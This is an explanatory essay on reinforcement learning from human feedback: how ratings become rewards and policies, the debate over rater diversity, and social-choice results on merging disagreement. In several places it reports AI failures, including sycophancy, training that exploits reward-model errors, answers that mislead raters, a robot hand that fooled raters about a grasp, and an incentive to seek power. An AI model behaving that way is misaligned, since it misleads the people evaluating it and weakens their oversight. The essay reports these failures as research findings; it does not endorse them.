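# Is reinforcement learning from human feedback flawed as a method, or by its choice of raters?

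## How RLHF turns people's ratings into a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's opinions of its output. Usually, people compare answers from a language model and pick the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict their picks, and developers then train the language model further to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method relies on most people being able to say which of two answers they found more helpful, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. It became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described it as a key part of how developers trained GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat.

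Those models also stated falsehoods, agreed with users who were mistaken, and favoured some political opinions over others. Some critics think such failures are built into the method. Its defenders reply that developers hired too few raters (the people who supply the ratings), or raters who were too similar, and that a larger or more varied group would fix most of the failures. Which side is right depends largely on how training uses the ratings.

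### From simulated robots to chatbots

The method took its present form in work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks that people can judge but may be unable to demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and chose the better clip, taking three to five seconds over each pair. They could also rate the two clips as equal, and the researchers left out any pair that contractors said they could not compare. About an hour of human time was enough to teach the backflip. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and a learned reward function supplied the feedback on the rest.

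Other researchers then applied the idea to summarising text, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to nearly everything a language model does. They began with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned only to continue whatever text it received. They first trained it to imitate example answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on those rankings. In the last stage, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored its answers without any human labels.

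The result was InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from its smallest version, which has 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Other raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

### From choices to scores

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices. The reward model has to turn choices like these into a number for every answer, including answers that no person has seen, and the bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for working out scores from paired comparisons. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The formula is:

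P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater picks A. That chance rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher, 88% if it scores 2 points higher, and 95% if it scores 3 points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the choices raters actually made are as probable as possible under the formula.

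The predicted choices depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt leaves those predictions unchanged, so scores can rank the answers to one question but cannot show that any of them is good. The quality of the comparisons therefore matters as much as their number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if every rejected answer was obviously bad, the model may learn to avoid crude mistakes but learn little about subtle truthfulness.

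The formula also relies on assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number captures them, only the difference in scores counts, and it makes no difference which rater did the comparing. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. The formula can still be a useful approximation, and researchers sometimes adjust it. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one option is plainly better.

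The fourth assumption bears most on the dispute about raters. Suppose A beats B in 73% of comparisons. Each rater might waver and pick A about three times in four, or 73% of raters might firmly prefer A while the other 27% find it offensive. The fitted gap is 1 in both cases, because the formula doesn't include who gave the rating or how much they cared. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, in terms of voting theory, that pooling many people's comparisons produces one score under an unstated rule for combining them, rather than uncovering a neutral "human preference".

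### From scores to behaviour

The last stage trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. Training it to chase the reward model's score and nothing else would be risky, because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those it learned from. So developers subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model. With π for the policy, π₀ for the starting model and τ for the size of the charge, training tries to maximise:

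average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are: the average, over the policy's own answers, of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. It is zero when the two agree everywhere. For a given reward model one can write down exactly which policy does best, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show (they write β for τ):

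π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

Suppose the starting model gives two answers, A and B, equally often, and A's score is higher by 1, so that raters choose A 73% of the time. If the developer sets τ to 1, the trained policy also gives A 73% of the time. With τ at 0.5 it gives A 88% of the time, and with τ at 0.1, 99.995% of the time. The ratings are the same in all three cases, but with τ at 0.1 the policy almost never gives B, which raters chose 27% of the time.

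The starting model matters too. If it gives A only 1% of the time, setting τ to 1 raises that to just under 3%, and an answer it would never give stays at zero however much the raters like it. In practice training only approximates the ideal policy, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimisation, which samples answers, scores them and shifts the model's probabilities a little at a time.

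Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, gets rid of the separate reward model. Take logarithms in the formula above and solve for the score:

r(x, y) = τ · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + τ · log Z(x)

The awkward Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference can go into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the language model can then train directly on the raters' choices by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute, but it has the same ideal policy as its target and uses the same formula for how people choose, so it has the same problem of merging raters who disagree. The two methods can therefore mostly be judged together in the dispute over raters.

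### Where people enter

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted their model to the preferences of particular people, mainly their raters and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. People influenced the model at several points, only one of which was rating.

Researchers can shape ratings through whom they recruit and what instructions they give. InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test that partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers. Their written instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but the researchers reversed this priority for the final evaluation. The researchers also suspected that the model gave long, hedged answers to simple questions partly because raters had been told to reward epistemic humility. Different raters following the same instructions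 would presumably have rewarded the same hedging. However, Lambert (2025) lists it as an open question whether professional raters apply the instructions or their own values, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, last revised in September 2026.

The choice of questions also matters, because raters cannot correct a model's handling of a question nobody asked it. Most of InstructGPT's comparison prompts came from customers trying OpenAI's models on its website. The company had admitted these customers from a waiting list whose first members were its own employees. About 96% of the data was in English.

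RLHF also merges raters' disagreements. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor judge most pairs of answers, so disagreement enters the data as inconsistent choices across pairs rather than as split votes. The reward model smooths over these inconsistencies. Where several people do rate the same pair, the designer must decide whether to record the majority's choice or the percentage on each side. Strength of preference also tends to get lost. Lambert describes rating scales that run from slight to strong preference, which developers reduce to a choice of A or B before training.

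### What human ratings do in training now

Human ratings play a smaller part in training language models than they did in 2022. Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training", which is all the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. In another piece, the model imitates example answers, and text from stronger models has largely replaced text by human writers. A third is reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. RLHF and its relatives dominate the piece between these two, where the aim is to improve style and meet preferences that people find hard to put into words. Even there, comparisons compete with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) treats comparisons and rubrics as the dominant forms of supervision where no program can verify the answer.

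AI models now do much of the comparing too, and price is a large part of the reason. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of a human comparison at about $1.30 and of a synthetic one at one to two cents, so $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or, for the helpfulness task, about 98,000 synthetic ones. They trained three small open models on each kind of data, and human data never gave better results at equal cost. On helpfulness, the results from human data exceeded the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but only with a budget of $13,000. On summarisation, they never matched it.

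An AI judge decided which answers won, and it might have favoured data labelled by another AI, although it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. The result is also about value for money in small models, so it does not show whether the largest developers can do without human raters. Lambert's account suggests that those developers do not think they can. Academic studies find synthetic preference data about as good, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also notes that industrial practice is so closed that outsiders cannot check whether a model behaves in the way its raters' instructions were meant to produce.

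Some of the raters may now be users. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) reproduce a ChatGPT screen where the user chooses between two answers, and they presume that OpenAI uses these choices to train later reward models. If so, these raters are unpaid and unscreened, and they have no instructions.

### What "better raters" could mean

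The call for a better pool covers at least four proposals, and they repair different things.

Hiring more raters of the same kind averages out individual mistakes. If they err independently, quadrupling their number halves the typical error of their average rating. But it doesn't reduce an error they all tend to make in the same direction, and the reward model learns that error more precisely.

Hiring more varied raters changes whose preferences the reward model averages. If users in some country find a certain tone rude and the current raters do not notice it, recruiting raters there will lower the scores of answers written in that tone. It will also add disagreement to the data, which the standard reward model still reduces to one number per answer.

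Expert raters can help catch mistakes that most people cannot see. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their raters to skip comparisons that called for knowledge they lacked, which is sensible but leaves the hardest questions with the least supervision. Better working conditions could also change the ratings that the same people give. Casper and colleagues note that employers often pay per example, which rewards cutting corners, and Lambert asks whether repeating a task shifts a rater's preferences.

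These aims can conflict. A panel of doctors, for example, is expert but does not represent patients. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team of raters small because they wanted close contact with people doing the job full time.

What counts as an improvement depends on what the raters are for, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the best rater then decides as the designers would. They may supply evidence, which calls for experts on factual matters and a cross-section of the public on what the public thinks. Or they may hold a kind of authority, like a small legislature, in which case they need to be a representative sample whatever their expertise. Screening raters for agreement makes sense for the first purpose and for factual evidence, but it removes the differences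 that a representative panel is meant to record.

### Telling the pool from the method

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into those that better practice could solve within the method and those that could be solved only by an approach that is no longer RLHF. They concede that the boundary is not sharp, but it suggests a way to test any particular failure. The failure came from the pool of raters if it disappears when only the raters change, and from the method if it would persist even with ideal raters.

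Researchers can carry out the second part mathematically, by assuming perfect raters and working out what the formulas produce from their choices. They can also simulate perfect raters, as Christiano and colleagues did when they replaced their contractors with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score.

Whether a failure is the raters' fault depends on what counts as an "ideal" rater. The more useful standard is the best pool that real people could form: large, varied, well paid, unhurried and expert where the question demands it, but still prone to human error. If the standard is instead an all-knowing rater, who would never reward a confident falsehood, then almost any failure is the raters' fault, and no developer can hire such a person. Casper and colleagues similarly hold raters to a human standard when they class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental,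 because people can give poor feedback even with perfect information and plenty of time.

The test also requires deciding whether the choices surrounding the raters count as part of the rater pool or the method. Instructions fit most naturally with the pool, since a developer can rewrite them without changing the training procedure. The rule for merging disagreements and the strength of the KL penalty belong with the method, because they affect how the ratings are used after the raters have finished.

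## The arguments for and against the method

People who argue about RLHF mostly take one of three positions. Some think it is limited in principle, so serious failures would remain even with the best raters. Others think it passes on what people collectively believe and value, so its faults are human faults. Still others want to keep the method but use a more varied pool of raters. These positions overlap more than they seem to. The critics with the longest list of problems think developers could solve most of the problems that come from raters, and the philosophers who want more varied raters also want to change how training uses the ratings.

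### Problems that better raters would not solve

Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF. They think better practice within RLHF could solve 13 of them. Solving the other 10 would require a different method, although better practice could make many of those less severe.

| Where the problem arises | Better practice could solve it | It would take another method |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and their feedback | Finding representative raters and getting good work from them; raters' harmful opinions; sabotage by individual raters; careless mistakes; raters who cannot see everything relevant; a biased choice of examples to rate | Tasks too hard for people to judge; answers that mislead raters; the trade-off between cost and quality; the trade-off between rich feedback and quick feedback |
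| Reward model | Expensive and indirect testing | One person's values do not fit a single score; nor do a diverse society's; wrong generalisations from correct ratings; training that exploits the reward model's errors |
| Policy | Unstable training; vulnerability to deliberate attack; biases from the starting model; loss of variety in answers | Failure in situations unlike those in training; an incentive to seek power |
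| Reward model and policy together | Shifts in the data as the two train together; judging how often to collect fresh ratings | None |

Their reasons for calling a problem solvable are mostly practical. Developers can select and train raters better, check their work, improve their working conditions and give them more information. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, raters watched a flat picture of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because raters could not tell this from moving towards it. A second camera angle would presumably have shown them the difference.

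Other problems come from the limits of human judgement. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Training can add to the problem because it favours whatever wins approval, including a confident tone in a wrong answer. Researchers have since run experiments to test this.

Asking raters only which option they prefer loses information about how much they prefer it, whoever the raters are. Casper and colleagues give an example with two types of action. Raters always value type A at 1. They value type B at 10 when they notice its merits, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. B is therefore worth 4 on average to the raters, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula puts A about 0.4 points ahead. If the starting model produces both equally often, the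 ideal policy produces A 60% of the time with τ at 1, and 98% of the time with τ at 0.1. Every rater in this example could be identical, so a more diverse pool would not help. Asking for a numerical score would capture how much better B is, but people find scoring harder than comparing and are less consistent at it.

However, a problem can be fundamental in this sense without being unique to RLHF. Any system that learns from a finite sample may generalise wrongly, and any project that pays for data must trade cost against quality. Casper and colleagues describe the difficulty of representing a diverse society as a limit of AI alignment in general (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want). They think developers can solve the problems they call rather unique to RLHF, which arise from training a reward model and a policy together. They also describe five of their 23 classifications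 as marginal. The list is therefore a strong reason not to rely on RLHF alone, but it is a reason to replace RLHF only where the replacement avoids the same problem.

That is roughly their own conclusion. They expect RLHF to keep a major role and want developers to add safety measures that fail in different ways. They think RLHF calls for particular caution because it optimises for approval, so people will struggle to notice many of its failures.

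### A basic solution, and the speed of feedback

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that gave the method its present form, has made only modest claims for it. Casper and colleagues quote him as calling RLHF a "basic solution" in 2023, meant to make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. His examples of harder problems included debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained on feedback help people evaluate other systems. Christiano was talking about the order in which to do the research, and a basic solution can be adequate for some jobs. It can work for making customer-service replies more polite, because most people can tell which of two replies is more polite. It is less likely to be adequate for long proofs, since very few people can find the errors in them.

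Another objection is that people cannot give good enough feedback fast enough. Speed matters because training pushes the policy towards answers unlike those people have rated, where the reward model is less reliable. Developers can pause to collect fresh ratings, but doing so too often wastes ratings, and waiting too long lets the policy reach answers whose scores mean little. Errors can also build up from one batch of answers to the next. Features that the reward model overrates become more common, while those it underrates disappear, so raters cannot correct the mistake.

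Casper and colleagues think developers can manage this, for example by tracking how far the policy has moved or training several reward models and checking where their scores differ. More raters would also help, because they would supply new ratings sooner. None of these measures helps when no rater can judge an answer, so the objection is harder to answer on quality than on speed.

### Objections to the wider project

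Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, accept that feedback has improved language models but call it "woefully insufficient" for safe and ethical AI. Their critique is sociotechnical, examining an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. In the published version, *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), they add that RLHF may be counterproductive if developers treat it as a complete solution.

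Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also criticize the criteria "helpful, harmless, honest", which researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed in 2021. In a later project, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues think this leads to inconsistent ratings and diluted ethical standards. They may be right, but this is an objection to how RLHF has been practiced, since a developer could write fuller instructions and keep everything else about the method.

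The critics' complaint about harmlessness applies whoever the raters are. In a related Anthropic method, an AI model picks the less harmful of two responses, even if both are harmful. Human comparisons have the same limitation, since the scores they produce only rank answers against each other. Developers could, however, add a separate question about whether either answer is acceptable.

Critics also argue that raters judge isolated examples, while many harms depend on how people use a system. Every rater may correctly judge that a chatbot's "I'm sorry" is pleasant. Over many conversations, though, such replies could encourage users to believe that the chatbot has feelings, and to trust it too much or treat it as a romantic partner. A rater who sees only one exchange cannot observe this effect.

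Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues conclude from these and other difficulties that aligning AI with human values is an impossible task "if seen from a purely technical point of view". Values differ between communities and change over time, and no dataset can cover every situation in which they matter. The researchers want laws and democratic institutions to play a larger part, and developers to build smaller models for limited purposes instead of general ones.

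If no purely technical method can settle which values an AI system should follow, then DPO, AI judges and written principles can't either, so the critique doesn't show that another way of training would do better. Someone could accept the whole argument and still use RLHF to make a limited-purpose model more polite. The critique works best against companies that present RLHF as a guarantee of safety or ethical conduct.

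### Whose faults does the model reflect?

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues report that AI companies and researchers often claim RLHF makes models conform to human values. That claim leads easily to the defence that people taught the model, so its faults are ours. Stated in full, this defence needs about four premises.

1. The reward model learns what the raters prefer.
2. The raters' choices express their own judgement.
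3. The raters judge as people in general would.
4. Training gives the policy those judgements without distorting them.

If all four are true, the model's behaviour reflects collective human judgement. All four are at least partly empirical, and they could be true of one model but not another.

Researchers can measure how often a reward model predicts raters' choices that were not in its training data, but a good result does not guarantee that the model has learned the reasons behind those choices. Casper and colleagues point out that many different reward models can fit the same ratings, even with unlimited data. For example, if correct answers in the data also tend to sound confident, a reward model may learn to reward confidence.

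Raters' pay and working conditions can affect their answers. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that raters have an incentive to give the answers they expect their employers to want, and that these employers are largely American or at least Western. Some raters also appear to use chatbots to do the work, in which case the ratings are not human judgements. Recruiting in more countries would not remove the incentive to do either.

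Recruiting raters more widely would partly help with the third premise, but even a global pool contains only people with the skills, equipment and opportunity to do the work. Surveys could measure how much their judgements differ from other people's.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a small τ can nearly eliminate an answer that more than a quarter of raters prefer. Such a policy could still roughly summarize majority opinion, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it mirrors what people think. Casper and colleagues similarly point out that standard methods treat disagreement as noise, so the majority view prevails.

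Even if all the premises were true, "people's judgements caused this" would not by itself imply "people in general are to blame". Developers choose the raters, the questions, the instructions and the value of τ. They also choose to train for approval, which can differ from what benefits people.

A more modest version of the defence is plausible, since some faults probably do come from misconceptions and tastes that most people share. But it gives little support to the call for a more diverse pool of raters. A representative sample of humanity would share those misconceptions and tastes, so replacing the present raters would do little to correct the resulting faults.

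### The case for more varied raters

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue that varied raters would make models more accurate and more ethical. They draw on philosophy of science to argue that people in different social positions notice different things, and that comparing their views exposes assumptions any one group would miss. Their example is primatology, where researchers used to explain social hierarchies mainly through the behaviour of males. The active role of females became apparent only when more women entered the field. Their ethical argument is that a narrow group of raters will pass on its moral biases, and a model trained on their ratings may overlook values that matter to everyone else.

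One objection is that letting more moral values into the process would make it less objective. One reply draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that people cannot keep values out of inquiry, partly because values affect whether they accept or reject a hypothesis. On her account, objectivity can come from a balance between values, or from open discussion among diverse participants.

Raters in ordinary RLHF don't discuss their choices with each other. The women who entered primatology could argue with their colleagues and show them evidence, whereas a rater picks A or B and normally never learns what anyone else picked. If five raters in a hundred notice a harm that the others miss, the reward model is trained to predict a 95% preference for the harmful answer. The epistemic argument is good, but it supports discussion between different people more than adding up their votes.

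González Barman and colleagues seem to recognise this, because their proposals go well beyond recruiting raters. They want developers to set up diverse panels to write the raters' instructions and monitor the process. They suggest letting raters who disagree discuss and revise their evaluations. They also want reward models that preserve disagreement, perhaps by using several models instead of one. Replacing the single reward model would change the method, so citing their proposals as support for changing only the raters leaves out part of their advice.

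One of their more tentative ideas shows why the parts depend on each other. They suggest asking some raters to judge as liberals and others as conservatives, to push the model in different directions. Suppose the groups are the same size and always disagree about a pair of answers. Both answers then get the same fitted reward, and the ideal policy gives them in the same proportions as the starting model. If the starting model gave the liberal answer 80% of the time, the trained model would too, even though the raters were evenly split.

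González Barman and colleagues call rater diversity an obvious remedy for only "some" of RLHF's problems, chiefly bias and political imbalance, and they doubt that any panel could represent the world's population. Developers would have to decide which differences count, whether to give neglected groups extra weight, and whether to exclude views such as racism. They propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a moral boundary, though someone would still have to interpret it.

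González Barman and colleagues accept that diversity may conflict with expertise. They mention a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, and ask how a more varied group of users might affect a model's accuracy. The figures do not show this, because they do not separate the effect of user feedback from that of other changes to the model. Giving experts' ratings more weight, as they suggest, might protect accuracy, but raters would no longer count equally.

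Bozzon, Yang and colleagues, in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, also start from feminist epistemology. They object to treating human values as universal because this obscures the question of which values a system should follow in a particular situation. A developer could recruit a very diverse pool of raters and still leave that question open.

### What diversity is supposed to do

How much the diversity of raters matters depends on their role. Of the three roles that Coyne describes, it matters least when raters extend the designers' judgement. If OpenAI wants its raters to decide as its researchers would, a pool that resembles its researchers suits that purpose. People may object to OpenAI having that much control, but replacing the raters will not reduce it while the researchers still define the right answer.

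Diversity can matter a great deal when raters supply evidence, but the right kind depends on the question. To learn what a community finds offensive, a developer would naturally sample it in proportion and record the percentage who hold each view. To learn whether an answer would actually harm someone, the developer needs people well placed to recognise different harms, even if they are a tiny share of the population. Adding raters helps when they judge independently and each is right more than half the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of 101 independent raters is right about 98% of the time if each is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

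If raters have authority, representation matters for its own sake, because their right to decide depends on their being a random and representative sample of the public. Proof that a less representative group gave more accurate answers would not settle who ought to decide. Coyne adds that the raters' authority also requires the developer to agree to respect their decisions.

People who have different roles for raters in mind can therefore disagree without noticing why. Casper and colleagues say that better selection and training can deal with raters who hold harmful opinions. That is sensible if raters are there to extend the designers' judgement or to provide evidence, but if they are there to represent the public, the company is vetting the public's representatives. González Barman and colleagues face a similar difficulty in calling for both representation and extra weight for experts.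 Expertise is a good reason to trust someone about a drug's side effects, but a poor reason to give them extra votes on a moral question.

Coyne's distinction also weakens the claim that a model's faults belong to everyone. He classifies InstructGPT's raters as extending the designers' judgement, because OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. InstructGPT's faults would then belong mainly to OpenAI. He reads Anthropic's 2022 project differently, because its researchers did not filter raters by agreement and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". Coyne warns that a company could advertise its raters as independent experts or public representatives while keeping control of the decisions, and so appear to pass on responsibility it still has.

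Mixed purposes could also make the ratings worse. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne thinks they could not have known whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. He suggests such instructions may partly explain why raters often disagree. This is plausible, but his argument is conceptual, and he leaves open how many of RLHF's failures, including sycophancy (the tendency to endorse whatever the user believes), come from such confusion.

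Coyne recommends separating the questions and using different raters for each. Designers could settle a chatbot's tone, people with relevant knowledge could check medication doses, and a representative sample could report what the community finds offensive. He would let the public decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, because he thinks refusing raises a question of democratic legitimacy even when the fact is clear. This is debatable, since a representative panel might vote for silence about an established fact.

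Separate groups of raters would still give conflicting ratings, and a model can give only one answer at a time, so someone has to decide how much each group counts. Coyne notes that ordinary RLHF already weights the groups implicitly whenever it combines all the ratings into one score, and that a case could be made for leaving the decision to designers, basing it on evidence or deferring to public authority.

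## Mathematical results on combining many people's judgements

Raters can disagree because some of them are wrong or because they want different things. Someone who approves a dangerous drug dose has made a mistake, but two people who disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be may both be reporting their tastes correctly. A more varied group of raters can help in both cases, but the reasons and the limits differ.

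### When there is a right answer

Suppose raters compare two answers to a factual question: a confident one that is wrong and a hedged one that is correct. A perfect judge would score the correct answer 3 points higher. Real raters tend to overrate the confident answer, and their error has three parts:

error = shared bias + group bias + personal noise

The shared bias is the average error across groups. A group's bias is its average error minus the shared bias. Personal noise is the remaining error, which varies from rater to rater and from day to day.

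Suppose raters have a shared bias of +5 points, a group bias of +8 in group 1 and −8 in group 2, and personal noise with a standard deviation of 20 points. Averaging over n raters divides the noise's standard deviation by the square root of n but does not change the shared bias.

| Raters | Average error | Typical variation around it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from group 1 | 13 | 2 |
| 50 from each group | 5 | 2 |
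| 500,000 from each group | 5 | 0.02 |

In this example, including both groups improves accuracy far more than adding raters from group 1. Ten raters, five from each group, would usually come closer to the truth than a million from group 1. But even a million raters split evenly between the groups would be off by 5 points. Because the correct answer is only 3 points better, they would rate the wrong one higher. If the noise follows a bell curve, a rater from group 1 chooses the wrong answer 69% of the time, compared with 38% for a rater from group 2 and about 54% for a rater drawn at random from a balanced pool.

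A pool of raters that matches the public does not necessarily cancel their biases. If group 1 makes up 80% of the public, a proportional pool is off by 9.8 points. Group 2 alone would be off by only 3 points in the opposite direction, a smaller error than even the balanced pool's. Developers could use this to choose raters only if they knew each group's bias, in which case they could subtract it instead.

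The calculation also assumes that raters' noise is independent. If many raters paste the question into the same chatbot, its mistakes act like a shared bias. So the value of diversity on factual questions depends on the sizes of the three parts, which can be measured only by experiment, and on whether training then strengthens the shared part. Separate theorems about sycophancy are about this second question.

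### When people want different things

Now suppose nobody is mistaken. Among a system's users, 60% prefer answer A by 3 units and 40% prefer answer B by 10 units. A unit is one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, and each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. The developer recruits raters who match the users perfectly. A's supporters choose A about 95% of the time, and B's supporters almost never do, so:

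P(A preferred) = 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.57

Yet B has the higher average utility. If everyone gets B instead of A, the 60% who prefer A lose 3 units each and the 40% who prefer B gain 10 units each, so average utility rises by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 units.

The error occurs because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. Someone who prefers an answer by 3 units already picks it 95% of the time, so a preference three times as strong can raise that rate only slightly. The same error occurs whenever A's supporters make up between about 52.5% and 76.9% of users. Below that range B wins most comparisons, and above it A has the higher average utility.

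Changing the raters could fix this example, but only by making them less representative. B would win if the developer raised the share of B's supporters among the raters from 40% to 48%. But to know that this was the right correction, the developer would need to know that B's supporters care more, which the comparisons don't show.

Average utility is open to objection as a goal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends it as a consequence of widely accepted axioms, but notes that the classic theorem concerns utilities for gambles rather than for definite outcomes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, point out that averaging treats an answer worth 2 to everyone the same as one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Multiplying utilities would favour the first answer, and a method called MaxMin-RLHF prioritises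 the worst-off group. The example also equates strong preferences with consistent choices, but someone who always picks British spelling over American may not care much about it.

These are good reasons not to treat the average as the only goal. They do not justify the result in the example, though, because training selected A for winning more comparisons, not for any of these reasons.

### When the policy mirrors the pool

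Perhaps RLHF should give each answer as often as people prefer it, instead of picking a winner. The ideal policy does this only when the starting model gives both answers equally often and τ is 1. In that case, the fitted gap of about 0.29 points between A and B makes the policy give A 57% of the time, which is how often raters chose it. With τ at 0.1, the policy gives A about 95% of the time. Any preference the starting model has between the answers also carries over to the policy.

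Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this bias persists even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case preference collapse. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and training only maximises reward, the policy never gives the answer that the other 49% prefer.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. For a fixed set of answers, this has the same effect as a neutral starting model with τ at 1. A neutral model would be a poor starting point for a language model, since most strings of words are gibberish, so the researchers apply the bonus only to text that resembles natural language. On their own measure, this reduced the gap between the policy and the reward model's proportions by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for the smaller OPT-1.3B, without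 changing the raters.

Mirroring makes sense when a user asks for a drink suggestion, but it makes less sense for a factual question on which 43% of raters hold a misconception, because the model would then give the wrong answer 43% of the time.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rating but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the rater's identity, a lapse of attention, and instructions that tell some raters to reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. The paper proves that, with more than two answers, a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to such data ranks them by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that here scores each answer by its average probability of beating the others.

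The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model free to give each answer any score. The proof is short. If the model predicted that an answer would win less often on average than it really does, raising its score would improve the fit. At the best fit, then, predicted and actual average win rates agree, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. (The published version adds a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

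Jean-Charles de Borda's rule is one of many, and the choice between them can decide the result. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters, who could just as well be raters ranking three answers:

| Number of raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
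| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C has the highest Borda count, at 54%, against 52% for B and 43% for A. Only six raters like C best, but it wins as a compromise because only four like it least. A wins under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places. Under ranked pairs, another established rule, B wins. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever answer wins, a majority prefers another.

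Halpern and colleagues add that, before training, developers often record only the majority's choice for each pair. This replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. Here each answer wins one, so all three tie. So the same 23 people can produce a win for A, B or C, or a tie, depending on a decision unrelated to recruitment.

Borda's rule also depends on which other answers are on the list. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of C to the example, and raters consider the two versions equally good. B now has a count of 53.6% and C has 52.9%, so B wins, although no rater has changed their mind. This matters for language models because they can easily generate many versions of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must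 be to count as duplicates.

Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of the nine raters whose order is B, C, A claimed to prefer A to C, their favourite, B, would overtake C and win. Siththaranjan and colleagues see this as a weakness in deploying RLHF. It is probably minor when the raters are contractors, who have little stake in any particular answer, and more serious when a company trains on its users' choices. A wider pool would bring in more people with a stake in the result.

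### When merging raters is harmless

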